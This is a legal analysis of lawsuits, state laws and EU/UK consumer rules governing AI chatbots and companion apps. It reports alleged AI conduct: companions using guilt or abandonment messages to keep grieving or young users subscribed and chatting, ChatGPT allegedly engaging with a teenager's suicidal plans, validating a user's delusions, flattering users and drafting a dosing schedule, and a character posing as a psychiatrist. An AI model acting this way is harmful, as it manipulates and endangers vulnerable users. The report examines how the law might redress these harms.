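The First Amendment limits what a state can order a chatbot provider to do. It doesn't protect false advertising, so Florida can ask a court to stop untrue safety claims. An order about how ChatGPT talks is harder to defend. As with the FTC's proposal on altered outputs, critics argue that developers make protected editorial choices when they train a chatbot. On this view, banning the word "I" is like telling a novelist not to write in the first person. Critics also argue that users have their own right to receive information.

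States can reply that they are regulating a product's design and that the speech argument would protect almost any software. Courts have not settled the question. In May 2025, early in a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. In a private suit over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow also argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

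Keeping all minors off ChatGPT is probably Florida's most vulnerable request, because minors also have First Amendment rights and many use the chatbot for schoolwork. Uthmeier sought a similar order against Snapchat, but in August 2025 a federal judge refused to make the company remove children's accounts because Florida's social media law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). An appeals court later let Florida enforce that law while an industry challenge continued. Florida's case against OpenAI relies on a general consumer statute that sets no age limit, so the judge would have to create one.

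### Suits by other states

*Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) predicted that Florida's complaint would become a "playbook" for suing chatbot companies, whether or not the state won. Other states soon followed. *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by 18 October eight states had sued the company under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, has also accused OpenAI of deceiving residents about ChatGPT's safety.

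Two more suits became public on 17 November. California accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance by developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Oregon's suit concerns child safety (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026). California's case may matter most to OpenAI because the company is headquartered there, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the state is regulating conduct outside its borders.

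Kentucky sued Character.AI's parent company in January 2026. It alleged that the company broke state consumer protection and data privacy laws by marketing its chatbots as harmless entertainment while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Kentucky can seek up to $2,000 for each wilful violation, but it may struggle to collect from a bankrupt company. A group of 42 attorneys general has challenged the company's plan to auction users' private chats (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026).

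States have used other laws too. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under its medical licensing law, alleging that a chatbot character had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The state does not have to prove that anyone lost money or became ill, since practising medicine without a licence is unlawful in itself. Utah's 2025 suit against Snap covers its My AI chatbot along with other features of Snapchat.

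### Laws written for AI companions

General consumer statutes leave a court to decide whether a companion's design is unfair. State chatbot laws set specific duties, so an enforcer only has to show that the provider failed to meet one. California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That definition could include a general-purpose chatbot with memory, but it excludes customer service bots.

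| Law | Main duties | Who may sue | Amount | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Tell users it is AI if they might think it is human; publish and follow a suicide-prevention protocol; for known minors, give a break reminder every three hours and limit sexual content | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | January 2026 |
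| New York companion law | Tell users it is AI at the start and every three hours; detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day | November 2025 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Similar disclosures, hourly for minors; suicide-prevention protocol; no manipulative engagement tactics on minors | Attorney general; consumers who lose money or property | Actual loss, which a court may triple within a limit, plus legal fees; civil penalties for the state | January 2027 |
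| Oregon SB 1546 | Disclosures; suicide-prevention protocol; limits on sexual content and engagement tactics for minors | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Disclosures and a suicide-prevention protocol, with stricter rules for minors | Apparently only the attorney general | Up to $5,000 per wilful violation | Apparently January 2027 |

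The most common duty is to disclose that the chatbot is software, and it is probably the least useful one for an adult who is attached to the chatbot. Many Replika users knew their companion was software and still mourned it when it changed. Reminders may do more for children, or for someone who is losing touch with reality during a long conversation.

Washington's rule on manipulation goes further by barring a companion from responding with simulated loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to end a conversation, a tactic researchers found on five popular apps. Washington's attorney general will only have to show that the provider used this tactic on a minor, while the FTC would have to prove that it caused substantial injury. The rule doesn't protect adults, and a family that sues will need to show a loss of money or property, so it can't recover compensation for distress.

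None of these laws protects a user from an agent's bad purchase. Ben would still have to rely on his state's general statute.

### What $1,000 per violation can add up to

Suppose a companion provider never sends the required break reminders to 20,000 minors in California with $15-a-month subscriptions. After a year, their lawyers argue that the missing reminders made the service worth 2% less. That is $3.60 per user, or $72,000 in total, which might not cover the expert witnesses' fees. With fixed damages of $1,000 each, the group could claim $20 million.

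The total could rise to $600 million if the provider skipped 30 reminders for each user and a court treated every one as a separate violation. Judges are wary of totals that large. In 2022 a federal appeals court told a trial judge to reconsider a $925 million award for about 1.85 million illegal robocalls, because an award that size might violate the company's right to due process.

The total could also be much lower, because SB 243 lets people sue only if the violation injured them. If 1,000 of the 20,000 users could show that the missing reminders had harmed them, for example by contributing to a dependence that needed treatment, the minimum would fall to $1 million. Because the sum is fixed, those users would not have to put a dollar value on lost sleep or distress, but they would still have to prove that they suffered it and that the missing reminders caused it.

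Fixed damages are most useful where an injury is real but has no market price, as with many of the harms that companions cause. They also give providers a reason to comply before anyone is hurt, since a required reminder costs almost nothing to send. But a provider may concentrate on duties that lawyers can easily count, such as reminders, and neglect the quality of what its companion tells a distressed user.

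### Federal attempts to override state laws

The AI industry and the Trump administration have argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American AI companies. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In the December 2025 executive order that led to the FTC's proposal on altered outputs, President Trump also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome.

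An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can override one, and a court has to agree that they have done so. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's original Artificial Intelligence Act. Congress does not appear to have passed a general override by early December 2026.

The companion laws are less exposed to federal preemption than most other state AI laws. Under the 2025 order, the administration's proposal to Congress should leave state child safety laws in place, and the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 also exempted anti-fraud and general consumer protection laws. A federal statute like that would probably leave Florida's claims about advertising and children's data alone. It could still block Florida's request to control how OpenAI develops its models,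 and it might override the parts of the companion laws that protect adults.

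## How do European and British rules treat manipulative AI services?

European consumer law has protected adults as well as children from manipulation since long before AI companions existed. The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The directive applies before, during and after a sale, including to foreign firms that target EU consumers, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it. National authorities and courts enforce the directive but have rarely used it against AI firms.

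### What the directive bans

The directive covers practices likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying, paying or staying subscribed. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even such a consumer's decisions.

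A misleading action gives consumers false information or presents true information deceptively. A misleading omission hides something they need to know, which can include the commercial purpose of a message. An aggressive practice significantly impairs consumers' freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer, even without threats, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

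Suppose Ana, who has told her companion that her mother recently died, tries to cancel her subscription.

| What happens | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The companion tells her that cancelling will erase their conversations tonight, but the provider keeps them for a year | Misleading action | Unfair if the false claim could change her decision |
| The provider hides a free plan that would let her keep the companion | Misleading omission | Unfair if she needed to know this to decide |
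| The companion sends repeated messages about being abandoned and mentions her mother | Aggressive practice, through undue influence | Unfair if the pressure is strong enough |
| She has to get through five screens and a final chat with the companion | Aggressive practice, through a barrier to cancelling | Unfair if the barrier is onerous or disproportionate |

The false claim about her conversations is the easiest to prove, because Ana can compare a screenshot with the provider's data policy. The messages about being abandoned are harder to prove a case on. A court could find that the provider has power over Ana, since it stores what she has confided and controls how the companion replies. But one sad message that she can dismiss with a tap probably doesn't limit her ability to decide, though 20 in a week might.

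Courts also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a serious misfortune. The provider could argue that none of its staff knew about Ana's mother. Its software had the information, but no court appears to have decided whether that counts as the provider's knowledge.

The directive also blacklists certain practices as always unfair, including telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A companion that tells Ana it will "die" if she cancels puts similar pressure on her. But the companion is not the trader, so she would have to rely on the general tests.

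A stricter standard protects groups who are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. If a trader could foresee that a practice would affect only such a group, a court considers how an average member of the group would react. Loneliness and grief are not among the listed characteristics. The European Commission's 2021 guidance treats these characteristics as examples, but courts don't have to follow the guidance.

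In June 2025, Italy's competition and consumer authority used the directive's rules to open a case against the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek. It was concerned that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case without a fine after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

### What one user or many users can claim

The directive originally left individual remedies to national law. A 2019 amendment, which has applied since May 2022, requires every member state to give harmed consumers access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Each country sets its own conditions. In Germany, for example, a consumer must show that the trader acted intentionally or negligently, and normally has one year to claim.

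If the companion's messages kept Ana subscribed for four extra months, she could claim 60 euros. Unlike a contract refund, this claim doesn't require a fault in the service. But she would have to show that the messages changed her decision, so evidence that she had already started to cancel would help.

Few people would sue over 60 euros, but under the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, approved consumer bodies can sue on behalf of many people at once. If 50,000 subscribers each lost 60 euros, the claim would be worth 3 million euros. A consumer body can also seek an order to stop a practice without proving that anyone lost money.

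Member states decide whether consumers must opt in to a collective claim for money or are included unless they opt out. Germany requires them to opt in, while Dutch law normally includes Dutch residents automatically. The losing side usually pays the other's legal costs, so a consumer body needs funding before it can sue a large provider.

Class actions are increasing across the EU, according to *Digital Fairness Act*, an analysis by the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody. In 2025 the Dutch foundation SOMI sued TikTok in Berlin, partly over the app's allegedly addictive design. No consumer body appears to have brought a similar case against an AI companion provider.

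### What the AI Act adds

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

Article 5 is much narrower than the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive because it requires significant harm. Ana's 60 euros would not be enough, but a serious mental illness caused by a companion could be. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that legislators did not design the Act with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

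Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule would help someone who met a chatbot on a dating site and thought it was a person, but not Ana, who chose an AI companion.

Neither Article 5 nor Article 50 of the AI Act gives users a right to compensation. Users can complain to a national authority, which can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 5, and up to 15 million euros or 3% for breaching Article 50. For larger companies, the higher figure applies. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. Consumer bodies can bring representative actions over breaches of the AI Act, but they can win compensation only if another law provides a right to it.

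### Italy's fine on Replika's provider

In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority announced that it had fined Luka, the provider of Replika, 5 million euros. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data and that its privacy notice was inadequate. Luka had also said that it excluded minors but had failed to check users' ages, and the checks it added later were still flawed. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its AI model.

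Luka could challenge the fine in an Italian court or settle by complying and paying half. No appeal appears to be public.

The fine is based on data protection law because that is the law this authority enforces. The case was also simpler than one about manipulation, since the authority could examine Luka's documents and sign-up process without having to prove that Replika had pressured or harmed anyone. The decision therefore does little to settle how intimate or persuasive an AI companion may legally be.

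The money went to the Italian state, not to Replika's users. Users have a separate right to compensation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers financial loss and distress, however minor. But the distress must result from the misuse of their data, so a user who became dependent on Replika would have to show that Luka's unlawful use of their data caused the dependence.

### Direct fines in the United Kingdom

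In April 2025, the UK replaced its version of the EU rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act keeps the bans on misleading and aggressive practices, but its definition of vulnerability expressly includes vulnerability caused by a person's circumstances. A recently bereaved adult should therefore qualify as vulnerable more easily than under the EU directive.

The CMA can now decide that a firm has broken these rules without going to court. It can fine the firm up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the firm can appeal. For a companion provider with a turnover of £20 million, the maximum fine would be £2 million. The CMA can also order firms to compensate consumers, so a British user might get money without suing.

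Individuals can sue over misleading actions and aggressive practices under older regulations that remain in force. They can cancel a contract within 90 days or get a discount of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on how serious the practice was. If a companion pressured a user into a £120 annual plan and a court judged the practice serious, the user would get a 75% discount and receive £90 back. Users can also claim damages for distress, which contract law rarely allows.

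These rights mainly protect people who entered a contract because a trader misled or pressured them. A user whose companion talked them out of cancelling might have to argue that each renewal was a new contract. Britain also has no equivalent of the Dutch system for consumer claims, so users would have to join a group claim individually.

The CMA does not appear to have opened a case against an AI companion. Its Copilot investigation is about subscription renewals, not manipulation by a chatbot.

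### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. This regulation and the proposed KIDS Act on child safety would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*.

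The change most relevant to Ana's cancellation is a longer blacklist, which would ban ten manipulative design practices outright, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). It would also ban presenting refusal as the wrong choice (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech summary). If a companion kept begging Ana to stay, an authority might no longer have to prove undue influence.

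Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also confirms that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. That would make it easier to challenge the manipulative farewells that researchers found on five popular companion apps, since those messages kept people chatting without necessarily making them pay.

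Sibony and colleagues also welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the circumstances must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Ordinary loneliness might not meet that test, though grief for a parent might.

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. A leaked draft included AI systems that simulate human relationships to prolong use, according to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. Companies would mostly have to let users switch such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that people would still have to protect themselves. The European Commission considered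 requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models.

An off switch suits autoplay better than a companion, because companion users are paying for the simulated relationship. A provider could let users turn off guilt-inducing farewells and unprompted messages, but attached users may be the least likely to do so. The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would be stricter where users are minors. Roeingh explains that providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency, though it is unclear how they could test for a harm that may take months to develop.

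The Digital Fairness Act would also cover AI agents. According to Dolejš, consumers would have to choose at first use whether the agent needs their approval for every contract, only certain kinds, or none. Someone in Ben's position could set a price above which the agent must ask. The choice would also leave a record that could help settle a later dispute about what the user had authorised.

Supporters argue that the current rules have not stopped manipulative design. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a statement from the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites a 2022 study that found at least one such practice on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 70% of respondents to the European Commission's consultation wanted binding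 rules on addictive design, though people who answer consultations are not a representative sample.

During the consultation, Apple, Google and TikTok argued that existing EU law already deals with these harms (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). The American technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the European Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It also argues that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could make books and television count as addictive, and that regulating platform design will lead to arbitrary enforcement.

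The lack of a diagnosis is a weak objection to a consumer law, because a firm can pressure people into spending time or money without making them ill. The vagueness is a more serious problem. Two people can spend three hours a day with the same companion, one happily and the other while trying to stop, and the provider would need to know which of them the law covers.

The proposal would let the European Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, so users could seek the same remedies, including compensation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on the text. The rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force, so Ana probably could not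 rely on them before 2028.

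## Can an American court treat a chatbot as a defective product?

To win a strict liability claim over a chatbot, a user or bereaved family must show that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The provider can raise defences such as free speech. A federal judge in Florida let such a claim against Character.AI go ahead in May 2025, but the parties settled before trial. No American jury appears to have decided a similar case by early December 2026.

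### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts developed strict liability in the 1960s for physical goods such as cars and power tools. Someone who buys a saw can't inspect its wiring, while the maker can test it and spread the cost of injuries across every sale. Courts have been reluctant to extend the rule to information, because a publisher that had to pay for every harmful error might publish much less.

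The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled that the printed book was a product but the ideas in it were not, so the publisher was not strictly liable. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass. It also said that software might count as a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do.

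A chatbot produces text, like a book, but it is also software with features that a company has chosen. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, required a court to distinguish the text from the features. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones* and later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. Garcia alleges that he became addicted within months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024.

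Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google on claims including product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app had harmed Sewell.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) treats the app as a product only where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia complained about design choices: the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. She also complained about content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide.

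Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning could undermine her distinction between content and design, since a lawyer can trace almost any sentence a chatbot writes to some design choice. For example, a character's request that a boy stay faithful to it is content, but a lawyer could trace it to the choice to train characters to express attachment. Later courts will have to decide how closely a design choice must be connected to the harmful words.

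The ruling also matters to developers whose models other firms use. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and supplied its computing power. Conway found these allegations enough for Garcia to sue Google as the maker of a defective component. She noted, though, that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public.

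Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim that the defendants had deliberately inflicted emotional distress on her. In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early. Rinkerman (2026) reports in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. So no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

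Courts have disagreed in the same way about social media. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two California rulings from 2023. A state judge decided that Facebook as a whole was more like a service. A federal judge instead asked whether each feature the plaintiffs challenged resembled a product. Her approach suits chatbots better because it can treat a missing age check, which has little to do with ideas, differently from a false statement about medicine.

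OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings. A subscription looks like a service because the customer never receives a copy of the model. But OpenAI supplies the same system to hundreds of millions of people, as a manufacturer does, and users can't inspect it. Plaintiffs can also quote OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT as a product, and Rinkerman notes that one family has done so.

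### What would make it defective?

In the best-known suit over ChatGPT, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, the teenager whose death Florida cites in its own complaint, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after he died. MLex's case summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists claims of strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

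California has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff needs to satisfy only one. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. A parent might reasonably expect a homework tool not to keep discussing suicide with a child. But the California Supreme Court limits this test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that ordinary people have no settled idea of how safe a language model should be.

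Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what new problems it would have caused. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. Many other states require the plaintiff to propose a reasonable alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court prefers the consumer-expectations test and does not require the plaintiff to propose an alternative.

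The Raines' most concrete complaint is that ChatGPT did not stop its conversations with Adam, even though OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They also allege that OpenAI automatically blocked requests for copyrighted song lyrics. If both allegations are true, OpenAI could detect the danger and block a response, so it would struggle to argue that it was technically unable to interrupt the conversations.

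Feasibility is only part of the test, because a detector also makes mistakes. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose a detector finds 90% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a group of one million users, it would correctly flag about 1,350, miss about 150, and wrongly flag about 10,000.

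| Users | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Showing signs of suicidal intent | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Everyone else | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

Only about 12% of the flagged users would be in crisis, so the response to a flag matters a lot. If ChatGPT paused the subject and displayed a crisis line, the nearly 10,000 others would lose a few seconds. If it called the police, those people might get a frightening visit for no reason. Human review at five minutes per case would take about 945 hours a week. At $30 an hour, that would cost about $28,000, or less than 3 cents per user, but strangers would read the private conversations of thousands of people who had never been in danger.

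Ending the conversation may not be safer either. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models leave abusive conversations, but instructed them not to do so when a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that ending a conversation during a crisis may make things worse. The Raines would have a stronger case for a design in which the chatbot stopped discussing suicide, kept talking with the user and alerted a parent or a trained person.

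If a plaintiff proposes a very mild interruption, such as a pop-up with a telephone number, it easily passes a cost-benefit test, but a jury may doubt that it would have changed anything. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

National Law Review suggests that language models may not fit the usual analysis because nobody programs a particular reply. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words. This makes it hard for a plaintiff to show which part of a model's training caused one bad sentence. The difficulty matters much less in a case like *Raine*, because a company can add age checks, detectors and parental alerts without understanding how the model works.

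Other alleged defects are harder to judge because users also value those features. The plaintiffs in several suits against OpenAI object to ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its humanlike empathy, its constant availability and its sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth. Memory can deepen an unhealthy attachment, but it also saves people from re-explaining a medical condition every day. A jury would have to weigh such benefits to users in general against serious harm to a few of them.

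A product with a sound design can still be defective if its maker fails to warn of a risk. California holds makers strictly liable for failing to warn of risks that they knew about or could have discovered from the science of the time. A notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not warn a parent that a child might become dependent on it. The plaintiff must also show that a better warning would have helped. In the Florida case, Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers, and Conway found this sufficient. At trial, a company could defeat such a claim by proving that the parent never read warnings or already knew about the risk.

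### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

In California, the defect must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, which normally means that the harm would not have happened without it. Chatbot cases often have unusually good evidence on part of this question, because lawyers can read every message and its timestamp. When the user has died, the lawyers still have to persuade a jury that the person would have lived if the chatbot had not had the defect.

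Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death. The main exception applied when the defendant had caused a mental condition that left the person unable to control the impulse. Many courts now also consider whether the death was foreseeable, which helps plaintiffs if the company's software had flagged the danger.

OpenAI could cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court refused to hold a church's counsellors responsible for the suicide of a young man they had advised. The court found that non-therapists had no general duty to prevent a suicide. The Raines can reply that they allege ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicide, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him harmful information, which goes beyond failing to prevent his death.

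Conway took a similar view of duty in Garcia's case. She found that Character Technologies owed a duty because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She rejected the argument that the company had the kind of control over Sewell that a hospital has over a patient.

In its answer to the Raines' suit in November 2025, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and banned everyone from using the service for self-harm. Misuse is a weak defence if the maker could have foreseen it, and a company that lets people sign up without proof of age should expect some teenagers to break its rules. A California jury can still reduce damages if the user was partly at fault. If the jury valued a family's loss at $5 million and found the user 30% responsible, the provider would pay $3.5 million.

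OpenAI also says that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT. A prior illness does not defeat a claim by itself, because a defendant is normally liable even if the injured person was already vulnerable, and must pay for making an existing condition worse. But a prior illness gives the jury another explanation for the death, so plaintiffs' lawyers emphasise cases without such a history. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents several families, says that 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no mental health problems before he used ChatGPT and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

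### Violence against other people and medical advice

Claims by victims of violence also involve the user's decision to commit a crime. In August 2025 a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, a federal lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI has failed to end that suit. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, is suing separately in a California state court.

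Adams was not the user, so OpenAI can't blame her for breaking its terms. Strict liability also protects foreseeable bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. Unlike a brake failure, though, the killing involved a choice by the user. Adams's estate must show that a delusional user's violence was foreseeable and that ChatGPT's responses contributed to the killing.

Vandana Joshi's suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises similar questions. She sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in May 2026 on behalf of the estate of Tiru Chabba, who was killed. Her main allegations, according to Rinkerman, are that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions, gave him information he used in his planning, and had no adequate way to pass dangerous conversations to a person. She also claims negligent entrustment, a doctrine courts usually apply to people who lend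 a car or a gun to someone they should not trust with it. She argues that OpenAI could have suspended the gunman's account.

OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. California requires therapists to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens, but a therapist knows the patient and has professional training. Joshi's case will be stronger if the messages revealed a specific plan and weaker if they were separate questions that many harmless users also ask.

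Two other suits filed in California in 2026 concern medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's blood supply (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept their daughter alive. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

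Causation may be simpler in these cases, since a medical expert can explain what happens when someone stops an anti-seizure drug. The product question is harder, because a chatbot's wrong advice closely resembles the wrong advice in the mushroom guide in *Winter*. The plaintiffs can argue that *Winter* is different because Putnam published someone else's book, while OpenAI's own system generated the advice and tailored it to one patient. They could also challenge a design choice, such as letting ChatGPT produce a personal dosing schedule at all.

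### The First Amendment

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim in Garcia's suit. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the Washington think tank AEI, quotes the company as saying that courts have consistently dismissed suits against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. That argument has plenty of support. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit that blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for a 19-year-old's suicide.

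Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why words assembled by a language model are expressive. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a decision by an AI system always reflects a human's expressive choice.

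Conway left the First Amendment question open and could have returned to it after seeing evidence about how the company shaped its characters. Headlines often made her ruling sound more final than it was, as in Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticises her analysis as cursory. That criticism has some force, because people plainly read a chatbot's replies as language.

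Even if a chatbot's output is speech, the First Amendment may not protect all of it. In 1997 a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, because the publisher had conceded that it intended to assist criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession. Unlike a song, though, a chatbot responds to one person and can react when that person mentions a crisis. The First Amendment defence is strongest against claims over particular sentences and weakest against claims over missing age checks or parental alerts, which OpenAI could add without changing what ChatGPT tells adults.

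### Section 230 and the autonomy defence

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Social media companies have used it to defeat many suits over users' posts. It does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

A chatbot provider has a much weaker claim to Section 230 protection than Facebook does, because its own model composes the replies. Joshi makes this argument in her complaint, before OpenAI could raise the defence. A provider could reply that its model learned from other people's writing and responds to users' prompts. That argument might succeed if a chatbot quoted a web page word for word, but it is less convincing for a new message written to one user. Conway's order does not discuss Section 230, and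 no appeals court appears to have decided how it applies to a chatbot's own output.

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI, for example, could not escape liability just by arguing that ChatGPT chose its words without human direction.

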